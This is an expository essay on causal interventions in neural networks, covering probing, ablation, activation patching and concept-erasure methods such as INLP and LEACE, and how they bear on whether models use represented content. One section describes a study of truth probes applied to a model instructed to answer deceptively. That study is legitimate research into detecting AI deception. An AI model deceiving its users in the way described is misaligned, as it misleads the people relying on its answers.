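# Causal interventions on neural network representations as evidence that content is used

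## What it means for a network to use what it represents

In a causal intervention on a neural network, a researcher changes some of the network's internal values, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares the new output with the original. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what networks do by examining their internal workings, use these experiments to argue that a network relies on a particular piece of information about its input. The argument also matters to philosophers of mind, since it bears on whether a system can behave as it does because of what its internal states represent.

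### Flipping a verb

In the sentence "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the verb agrees with "author", even though the plural "teachers" is closer. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, gave sentences of this kind to BERT, a 2018 language model trained largely to fill in missing words. They hid the main verb and checked whether BERT gave a higher probability to "is" or "are". BERT got 91.7% of the verbs right. Hao and Linzen then edited the model's internal state in a way meant to make singular subjects plural and plural subjects singular, and after this edit BERT got 84.6% of the verbs wrong.

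BERT turns each word of the sentence (or piece of a word) into a list of 768 numbers and passes these lists through twelve stages of computation, called layers. Each layer computes new lists from those of the layer below, mixing information from the other words into each word's list. The list for one word at one layer is called an *activation*, written h. Later layers receive information about the sentence only through these activations.

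A list h of 768 numbers represents a point in a 768-dimensional space. A *direction* b in that space is also a list of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1. The coordinate of h along b, usually written λ, measures how far the point lies in that direction. It is calculated by multiplying h and b entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, in two dimensions, if h = (3, 1) and b = (0.6, 0.8), then λ = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6b from h makes the coordinate zero. Subtracting twice as much gives (−0.12, −3.16), a mirror image of h whose coordinate along b is −2.6 and whose coordinate along the perpendicular direction is unchanged.

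Hao and Linzen trained simple classifiers to tell singular from plural subjects by their activations, and took from these classifiers eight perpendicular directions that together seemed to mark number. Their edit was

h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ₈b₈),

where α sets the strength. At α = 1 the eight coordinates vanish, and at α = 2 they change sign. The largest effects came at α = 5, which leaves each coordinate at minus four times its old value. Hao and Linzen reasoned that if the edit merely removed the information, accuracy should fall to about 50%, since BERT would be guessing. Only an edit that planted the opposite number should push accuracy well below that.

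The 84.6% figure comes from editing every word's activation at layer 8. When Hao and Linzen edited only the subject's activation at that layer, BERT still got 57.5% of the verbs right. At layer 12, the edit worked only with directions they had found at the position of the hidden verb, which lowered accuracy to 7.6%. Number information apparently starts at the subject, spreads over several words in the middle layers, and ends up where the model produces the verb.

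Later work on other models found similar results. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia-1B on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The model favours the correct verb by an average of 3.48 in log probability. They replaced the output of one attention head (a component that carries information from one word position to another) with its output on the other sentence of the pair, and the preference reversed to −1.25. Replacing only a single direction within that output moved the preference slightly further, to −1.50, while replacing the other 255 dimensions left it at 3.71. Changing the subject itself moves the preference to −3.48, so the head accounts for only part of the effect.

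The direction can carry over between languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used only English sentences to find a direction for grammatical number in Gemma 2B. Adding it to the model's activations on Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model predict plural verbs, and subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects made the model predict singular ones. The model's other leading predictions stayed mostly the same. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied 29 languages and five families of models and found considerable overlap in the attention heads that matter for agreement, especially among languages whose verbs change form with the subject.

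### Three claims

We could sum up these results by saying that the network represents the subject's number and uses that representation to pick the verb. This summary combines three different claims, each stronger than the one before.

When a network produces a verb that agrees with its subject, we can make three increasingly strong claims about how its activations represent the subject's number. The weakest is that number is *decodable*, meaning that someone can predict from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. A stronger claim is that the network *uses* this information, meaning that its later computation depends on it in producing the verb. The strongest is a claim about the *relevance of content*, that the verb comes out plural because the activation represents the subject as plural, and that no other property of the activation would explain this.

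Information can be decodable from a network without the network using it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond uses it. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), a classifier's accuracy suggested that number information becomes available in a language model after layer 7. Yet deleting the sub-networks that appeared to compute subject number did little harm to agreement, whichever layer they were in. This may be because several parts of the model compute the same thing, so that removing one has little effect. The result therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the information. Hao and Linzen concede the same limitation in their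 own method, which can show that BERT uses an encoding of number but can never prove that it doesn't.

The word "representation" makes the three claims easy to confuse. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that machine learning researchers use the word for any internal activation, while philosophers of cognitive science reserve it for states that help to explain behaviour. Harding proposes three criteria for the philosophers' sense. The activations must bear information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

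The last criterion, misrepresentation, has no counterpart in decodability or use, and it shows what attributing content to a state is supposed to add. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, Pythia-1B's remaining errors occur when the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets". One possible explanation is that the model misrepresented the subject as plural. A state can be mistaken only if it is about something, so this explanation makes sense only if some state inside the model was about the subject's number.

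### The soprano and the glass

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. For example, the lines on a map represent terrain, the firing of a group of neurons can represent the presence of a predator, and an activation's coordinate along some direction can represent that a sentence's subject is plural. The LessWrong essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* notes that interpretability researchers often blur the two by using "feature" both for a neuron or direction inside the network and for a property of the input, such as the colour red.

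An intervention acts on a representation's vehicle, the activations that carry its content. Hao and Linzen changed numbers in BERT, and the later layers multiplied and added the new numbers as they would any others. Harding makes the general point that the vehicle is what interacts with the rest of the system. Even a perfectly clean demonstration that a network uses a representation therefore leaves open what the content contributed.

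The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to show that the meaning of a state can help to cause behaviour. In 1988 he illustrated the problem with an example that *Dretske and the causality of reasons* takes as its starting point. A soprano sings a plea at a high pitch, and a glass shatters. The words mean something, but "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect". Nonsense syllables at the same pitch and volume would also have broken the glass.

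Suppose that, in an experiment, the soprano sings the same plea an octave lower and the glass survives. She returns to the original pitch and it breaks. These trials show that her singing causes the breakage, and her singing has a meaning, but that doesn't show that the glass broke because of what she was asking for. Similarly, even if a network relies on a state and that state represents plurality, we need further support to conclude that the network relies on the state because it represents plurality.

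The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains the distinction in terms of events and their properties. Suppose somebody slips on a yellow, slippery banana peel. The peel causes the fall, but only its slipperiness is relevant, because a slippery peel of another colour would have caused the same fall and a yellow peel with a good grip would not. We can test whether a property is relevant by varying it while holding the other fixed. This is easy with the soprano, who can change the words and keep the note, but much harder with BERT. An edit that makes an activation represent "plural" instead of "singular" does so by changing the activation, so vehicle and content change together.

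It is also unclear which content to assign to the direction in Gemma 2B. The direction might represent that the subject is plural, that the coming verb should be plural, or just that the word "are" is likely. The Spanish result is strong evidence against the last reading, because a direction that only promoted an English word would not flip Spanish verbs. But the result doesn't distinguish between the first two, because the subject and verb of a grammatical sentence always agree in number.

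The comparison with the soprano may understate the role of content in networks, because training shaped BERT's later layers to respond to states that go along with grammatical number, whereas nobody built the glass to respond to pleas. It is disputed whether that history gives content a role that the soprano's words lack, and there is a much older version of this dispute about human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) frames it as the question of how something mental could be a cause "qua mental", meaning in virtue of being mental.

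### What counts as a cause

Most of this literature relies on an interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward has developed in most detail. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while all other variables in the system stay fixed.

A barometer illustrates why the definition requires intervening rather than just observing. Low atmospheric pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings on a storm, so the reading is a good guide to the weather. But forcing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = x) means that somebody set X to x, which cuts X off from its usual causes. If X is the reading and Y is the storm, P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y).

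A network might encode whether a subject is singular or plural in a coordinate that it doesn't use to choose the verb form. The subject's number could determine both the coordinate and the verb through separate paths. A classifier could then decode number from the coordinate without error, even though reversing the coordinate would not change the verb.

Not every way of changing X is a fair test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets them out, Woodward's requirements on an intervention I are these:

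- I alone determines the value of X.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I affects Y by such a route.
- Causes of Y that do not lie on the path from I through X to Y keep the values they had.

A drug trial without a placebo group violates the requirement that an intervention affect the outcome only through the cause being tested. Being given a pill may make patients feel better because they expect it to, even if the drug is inert.

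Neural networks suit this test unusually well. Neuroscientists also intervene, using drugs that target particular receptors, gene knockouts, or light that switches on modified neurons, but they can measure and control only a small part of brain activity. Millière and Buckner note that researchers have full access to a network's architecture and weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They can read every internal value, overwrite any of them exactly, and run the same sentence again with everything else at that layer unchanged. They can also run the network without the intervention to see what would have happened, instead of having to estimate it.

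The bypass requirement is still a concern, because one activation carries much besides number. A crude edit could make the verb wrong just by damaging the model's predictions in general. Hao and Linzen checked for this by making the same kind of edit on words other than nouns and verbs, and found no effect on how well BERT predicted them. Editing eight random directions instead raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 52.8 on average. This is good evidence that the number directions are fairly specific, though it does not show that they carry only number in nouns and verbs.

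Even with full access to a network, researchers still have to work out which variables to consider. The 768 numbers in a BERT activation come without labels, and Millière and Buckner observe that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless as an explanation of what it does. Researchers have to propose, for example, that a certain direction stands for subject number, and they can test such a proposal in several ways. In *probing*, they train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the input from the activations, without intervening on the network. In *ablation*, they delete a component of the network or the information it carries. In *amnesic probing*, a more selective kind of erasure, they remove one decodable property from the activations and measure the change in behaviour. In *activation patching*, they run the network on one input, the base,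 and replace part of its activation with the value from another input, the source. In *steering*, they add a chosen vector to the activations to change the output in an intended way. In *causal abstraction*, they write down a simpler algorithm that might describe the network and check whether interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

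## What decoding information from activations shows

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and researchers found many properties they could read from activations. This work also started a long debate about the value of such findings.

### Training a probe

To train a probe for grammatical number, a researcher runs the network on many sentences, records an activation h for each, and labels each sentence's subject as singular or plural. The probe takes h as input and assigns a probability to each label. Training adjusts the probe to give the correct labels higher probability, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on new sentences, because it could do well on the training sentences by memorising them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and turns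 the result into a probability. Other probes are small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns.

We can state what a successful probe establishes using Shannon's measure of information. Let Z be the property, here the subject's number. The entropy H(Z) measures how uncertain Z is before we know anything about the sentence, and H(Z|h) measures how uncertain it still is, on average, once we know the activation. The information that h carries about Z is the difference:

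I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

If half of the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. We can't calculate H(Z|h) directly, because that would require p(z|h), the true probability of each label given the activation. But the probe supplies an estimate, q(z|h), and its cross-entropy loss L is the average of −log₂ q(z|h) over the correct labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* how the two are related. Since −log₂ q equals −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), averaging gives

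L = H(Z|h) + (the average of log₂(p/q)).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. So L is at least as large as H(Z|h), and therefore

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

Suppose a probe gives the correct number a probability of 0.9 on every sentence. Its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so h carries at least 0.85 bits about number. In fact h carries the full bit, because the number with the higher probability is always correct. The bound is lower only because the probe gives that number a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. If a probe always gives both numbers a probability of 0.5, its loss is 1 bit, so the bound is zero and h could carry any amount of information about number. In practice, L is estimated from a finite set of test sentences.

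### When every property is present

A good probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the same may be true of nearly every property of the input.

A network computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain more information about the input than the input does. If no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations determine the input exactly, so they can't contain less information either. Pimentel and colleagues make what they consider a mild assumption, that BERT gives different sentences different embeddings, and conclude that BERT's embeddings carry exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the original sentence.

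*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that many current transformer language models map different texts to different activations. The paper also reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains that the proof covers decoder-only models, which process each word using only the words before it, and that its main result concerns the final activation at the last word. The result holds "almost surely", which means that exceptions have probability zero if the initial weights come from a continuous distribution. The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. In the models it covers, each layer's activations, taken together, must also differ between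 texts, because the final activation depends on the text only through the layers below it.

In such a model, we can recover from any layer whether the subject is plural and whether the fourth word contains the letter "e". Encrypting a message with a fixed key also preserves all its information, but a reader without the key can't use the result. Decoding can therefore be evidence about what the network does only if we consider how easily a probe can extract the information.

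### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe learning the task itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". They also built a *control task*, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

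| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe learns meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo organises words. The choice of measure can also change which layer looks most grammatical. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

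Pimentel and colleagues rejected the idea behind this test. They argued that if probing means estimating I(Z;h), a better probe always gives a tighter bound, and it makes no difference whether the probe "extracted" the tags or "learned the task". Their own experiments support part of Hewitt and Liang's worry, though. In eleven languages, they compared BERT's activations with a baseline that contained only the identity of each word. BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech in only five languages. They gave more information about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but never by more than 12%. Much of the information that a part-of-speech probe gets from BERT is apparently the word's identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offered a compromise that measures both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

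Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

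### Properties a network has no need for

A selective probe may still detect information that the network doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created such a case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, drawing on a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. One set of networks trained on only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this data, so it couldn't help with the task. A second set trained on the same number of pairs, but with mixed tenses.

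For one typical architecture, probes then decoded tense with 82.8% accuracy from the networks for which tense had been useless and 82.9% from those for which it had varied. Chance was 50%. The same experiment with subject number gave 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings the networks started with, which are lists of numbers learned from other text. When the embeddings started with random values instead, accuracy on tense fell to around 63%, but it was still above chance and still about the same in both sets. The filter for past tense was imperfect, since its labels matched the standard benchmark's only 89% of the time. A further experiment avoided this weakness by using artificial strings. The networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could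 detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

These experiments show that the networks did not need tense or the letter "c", but it would take an intervention to show whether either affected the networks' answers.

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brains. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. In one brain-imaging study, a classifier identified the motion that people were watching with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from area V5/MT+. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Decoding can also fail to detect information that a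 region represents. Imaging of certain face-sensitive regions in macaques did not reveal which face the animal was seeing, although recordings from single neurons showed that those regions strongly represent it.

### A probe for truth

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the information a linear probe decodes with what changes a model's behaviour. The probe detects whether a statement is true, and the researchers applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model had been instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively.

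Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from 16,384 learned ones. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, then h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, and a probe with weights w computes approximately Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ). They ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures alignment with the probe, and again by how much a small change in fᵢ would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. Chance would produce an overlap of less than one, but 88 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were still missing from the other list.

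They then deleted features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features on only the probe's list and 1% for random features. The model's answers remained well formed throughout. Deleting the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's readings, about five times as much as deleting the shared features did.

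The contrast is less sharp than these figures suggest. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and measured flips on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Ranking by alignment also ignores how active a feature is, and a rarely active feature contributes little to the probe's readings however well it aligns. Features selected with activity taken into account flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the best-aligned features. Tiwari and colleagues also started from a probe direction that was already known to affect behaviour. They found that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which parts of that direction matter.

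### Service and food

A probe can also be accurate without measuring the property it is named after. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises the service, and let N be the same for the food. One score equals T and another equals T + 0.5N. Reviews that praise the service get at least 1 on the second score, and reviews that criticise it get at most 0.5. Both scores separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the second score also rises when only the review's opinion of the food improves.

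Real probes behave similarly. Klein trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B activations to predict a reviewer's opinion of the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. He then ran the model on pairs of reviews that differed only in what they said about the food. Among probes statistically as accurate as the best one, changing the food opinion moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the corresponding gap, even though 65 of these probes were practically tied at an AUROC of about 0.998.

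Most of the effect came from the probes' training data. It shrank or largely disappeared when Klein trained them on data in which the two properties were uncorrelated. When he made first-person wording correlate with sentiment, the probes responded to it, although the two are unrelated in natural reviews. Because Klein edited the text, his results show what a probe's score tracks but not what the model does with the information. But anyone who edits activations along a "service" direction taken from such a probe may be changing information about food as well.

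### Decodable everywhere, effective in a few layers

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared probing with ablation layer by layer in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. They gave it text-only navigation problems, where it had to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and text-only logic problems, where it had to evaluate expressions built from words like "True" and "and".

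A probe on the full activation identified the kind of problem the model was working on with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues then removed each activation's component along a single direction that separates the model's representations of text from those of images. Removing it at layer 5 alone lowered accuracy on navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logic problems by 5.6. Removing it at layer 20 did not lower accuracy. The navigation problems are yes-or-no questions, yet accuracy on them was only 42% before the intervention, so some of the drop may reflect malformed answers.

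This comparison isn't yet fair, because the probe and the ablation targeted different things. Zhang and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to vocabulary, since only navigation problems contain words like "left" and "forward". A fairer comparison uses a probe trained only on the coordinate that the ablation removes. This probe's accuracy averaged 94% over layers 0 to 6, yet removing the coordinate at any one of layers 0 to 4 lowered the model's accuracy by at most 6 points. Many random directions separated the two kinds of problem about as well. To rule out vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on navigation problems alone. At layer 5, these probes classified whether the path ended ahead of or behind its start with 84% accuracy, against 67% for always guessing the more common answer, so the model encodes something about the path itself.

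Probe accuracy was a worse guide to causal effect in other models in the study. In the part of BAGEL that handles image understanding, a probe on one direction identified the kind of problem 73% of the time, but removing that direction did not selectively impair spatial reasoning. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing a direction at layer 8 lowered the score on a task about coloured objects by 75.7 points. That direction distinguished navigation from logic with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%, so choosing directions by probe accuracy would have missed it.

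### What success and failure are worth

Ravichander and colleagues remark that a negative result from a probe can be more informative than a positive one. If later layers use the subject's number to select the verb form, they must extract number from the activations. A probe that can compute whatever those layers can should be able to extract it too, given enough training data. If such a probe fails, that is evidence that the network doesn't use number at that point, even if the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues guarantees that the information is there in some form.

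The strength of the evidence depends on the probe. A linear probe may miss a property that later layers read non-linearly, and a probe trained on too little data may miss it too. A probe may also be applied in the wrong place. Hao and Linzen's results suggest that BERT's middle layers spread grammatical number over several words, so a probe restricted to the subject could miss some of the information the model relies on. The macaque recordings show the risk of concluding too much from a single failed decoder.

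A successful probe makes it plausible that the model uses the decoded information, and suggests where to test this. Hao and Linzen took the directions for their edits from probes, and amnesic probing also begins with a property that a probe can decode. Zhang and colleagues recommend probing as a low-compute way to decide which layers to intervene on first. In Chameleon-7B, the probe on the single coordinate would have narrowed the search from 32 layers to the first 16, but it took ablations to find layer 5.

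## Removing information to test whether it is needed

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced amnesic probing. They reasoned that if BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, removing that information from its activations should make its predictions worse. Barez and colleagues point out that activation patching instead tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

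### Projecting a property away

Amnesic probing starts with a linear probe. Suppose the probe separates singular from plural subjects along a direction b. We subtract (h·b)b from each activation h, as in Hao and Linzen's edit at α = 1. The edited activations lie in the probe's *null space*, where its weighted sum is always zero, so this probe can no longer separate the two classes.

After one direction is removed from the activations, a new probe may still detect the property, because several directions can each carry part of it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a new probe and removes the direction it finds. Elazar and colleagues stopped INLP when the latest probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class. They then passed the edited activations to the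 rest of BERT and measured how often it predicted the right word.

To see what one projection does, suppose that activations have only two coordinates, that plural subjects average (2, 1), and that singular subjects average (−2, −1). Suppose also that the probe's direction lies along the line through these averages, so that b = (2, 1)/√5. For the activation h = (3, 0), h·b is 6/√5, and the edit gives

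(3, 0) − (6/5)(2, 1) = (3, 0) − (2.4, 1.2) = (0.6, −1.2).

The edit moves both class averages to (0, 0), but it also changes the second coordinate of h from 0 to −1.2. If later layers read the verb's tense from that coordinate, the edit disturbs tense as well as erasing number. No edit that removes number could avoid this completely, because plural subjects average 1 on the second coordinate and singular subjects average −1. If that coordinate kept its values, a probe could still use it to guess number.

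### Parts of speech in BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from BERT's final activations: coarse part-of-speech tags (12 classes), fine part-of-speech tags (45 classes), dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as being its subject), named-entity labels (such as person or place), whether a word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any erasure because it could see the words it had to predict.

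| Property erased | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after removing random directions (%) | Accuracy after restoring labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
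| Phrase end | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Removing almost anything from an activation can hurt a network, so Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with removing the same number of random directions. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by about 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by under 5, which is good evidence that something in the erased directions matters. The result for fine part of speech is harder to interpret, because removing random directions already lowered accuracy by 38 points.

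For dependency labels, the comparison means very little. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions left an accuracy of 12.31%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels are important for word prediction, but their evidence is a 5-point gap between two versions of BERT that could both barely predict words. In a second experiment, they hid the words that BERT had to predict, and the number of directions removed reached 820, which is possible because the directions can overlap. Erasing dependency labels and removing random directions both left an accuracy of 4.67% in that experiment.

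Erasing a property may also remove information that correlates with it, such as a word's position in the sentence when the property is part of speech. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues attached a code for the correct label to each erased activation and retrained BERT's output layer to use it. They called this a selectivity control, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can explain the earlier drop in accuracy.

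Accuracy recovered for most properties, but 94% is too low a standard for full recovery, because attaching the labels to intact activations and retraining raised accuracy to 97% or 98%. By that higher standard, coarse part of speech recovered fully and fine part of speech fell about 5 points short. Recovery also doesn't prove that the erasure removed only the label. The retrained output layer might be using the label to compensate for other lost information, and Elazar and colleagues concede that the erasure may have removed unrelated properties too.

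The pattern of BERT's errors is more convincing. When the words were hidden, erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82.29% to 16.64%, while random removal left it at 83.53%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%. BERT also predicted content words more often where function words belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. We would expect errors like these if BERT no longer had information about what kind of word was needed.

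Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's final activations slightly improved its accuracy at predicting words, even though probes could detect the boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues took this as an example of information that BERT encodes but doesn't use. However, the result concerns only BERT's last step, which turns the final activations into words. When they hid the words and tested earlier layers instead, erasing phrase starts at layers 5 and 7 and phrase ends at layer 6 reduced accuracy most.

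Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Six data points are weak evidence, especially since the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738.

### Removing fewer directions

INLP needs so many directions partly because it chooses them with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that draws its boundary according to the points closest to the other class and ignores most of the rest. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed *mean projection*, which removes the direction from one class's average to the other's, as in the example above. On a set of word embeddings, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers, while INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP had appeared to do better on some tests of bias and word similarity, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues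 got the same improvements by adding random projections to theirs, so INLP's later steps apparently did little more than random projections would.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* why removal should target class averages. A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output for the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, the probe therefore gives each class the same output on average and can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. They also proved the converse, that a linear probe can always beat a constant guess if the averages differ.

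Many edits make the averages equal. Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), picks the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance. For two classes, the formula reduces to

h̃ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. Mean projection also shifts each activation along δ, but LEACE takes the spread of the data into account in deciding how far.

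In the earlier example, suppose the two classes are equally common and that, within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated and the first has eight times the variance of the second. LEACE then moves (3, 0) to (2, −0.5), while mean projection moves it to (0.6, −1.2). LEACE still moves both class averages to (0, 0). It moves some other points further than mean projection does, but its average squared change is smaller.

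Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the original BERT experiments with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after erasure and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before erasure was 94.12%.

| Property erased | INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
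|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

The original finding for fine part of speech did not replicate with INLP. The method now had to remove 765 directions to erase the property, and removing that many random directions lowered accuracy more than the erasure did. Mean projection and LEACE had to remove only 45 directions and clearly lowered accuracy, while accuracy in their random controls stayed close to 94%. With either of these two methods, restoring the labels brought accuracy to between 96.5% and 97% for all three properties. The results therefore still support the claim that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller. Erasing fine part of speech lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points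 instead of 82, and erasing coarse part of speech lowers it by 4 to 7 instead of 32.

The random control is easier to pass with these methods. On average, 45 random directions in a 768-dimensional space account for only about 6% of the activations' variance, and directions that separate parts of speech may well account for more. A stricter control would remove directions that are unrelated to parts of speech but account for as much variance as those that separate them.

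The choice of erasure method can also change which layer seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

Because LEACE makes such small edits, Belrose and colleagues could also erase part-of-speech information at every layer of larger language models. They fitted each layer's edit with the earlier layers' edits already applied, since each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. In LLaMA 7B, this raised prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an older linear method, raised it to 3.24, so using SAL alone would have greatly overestimated the effect.

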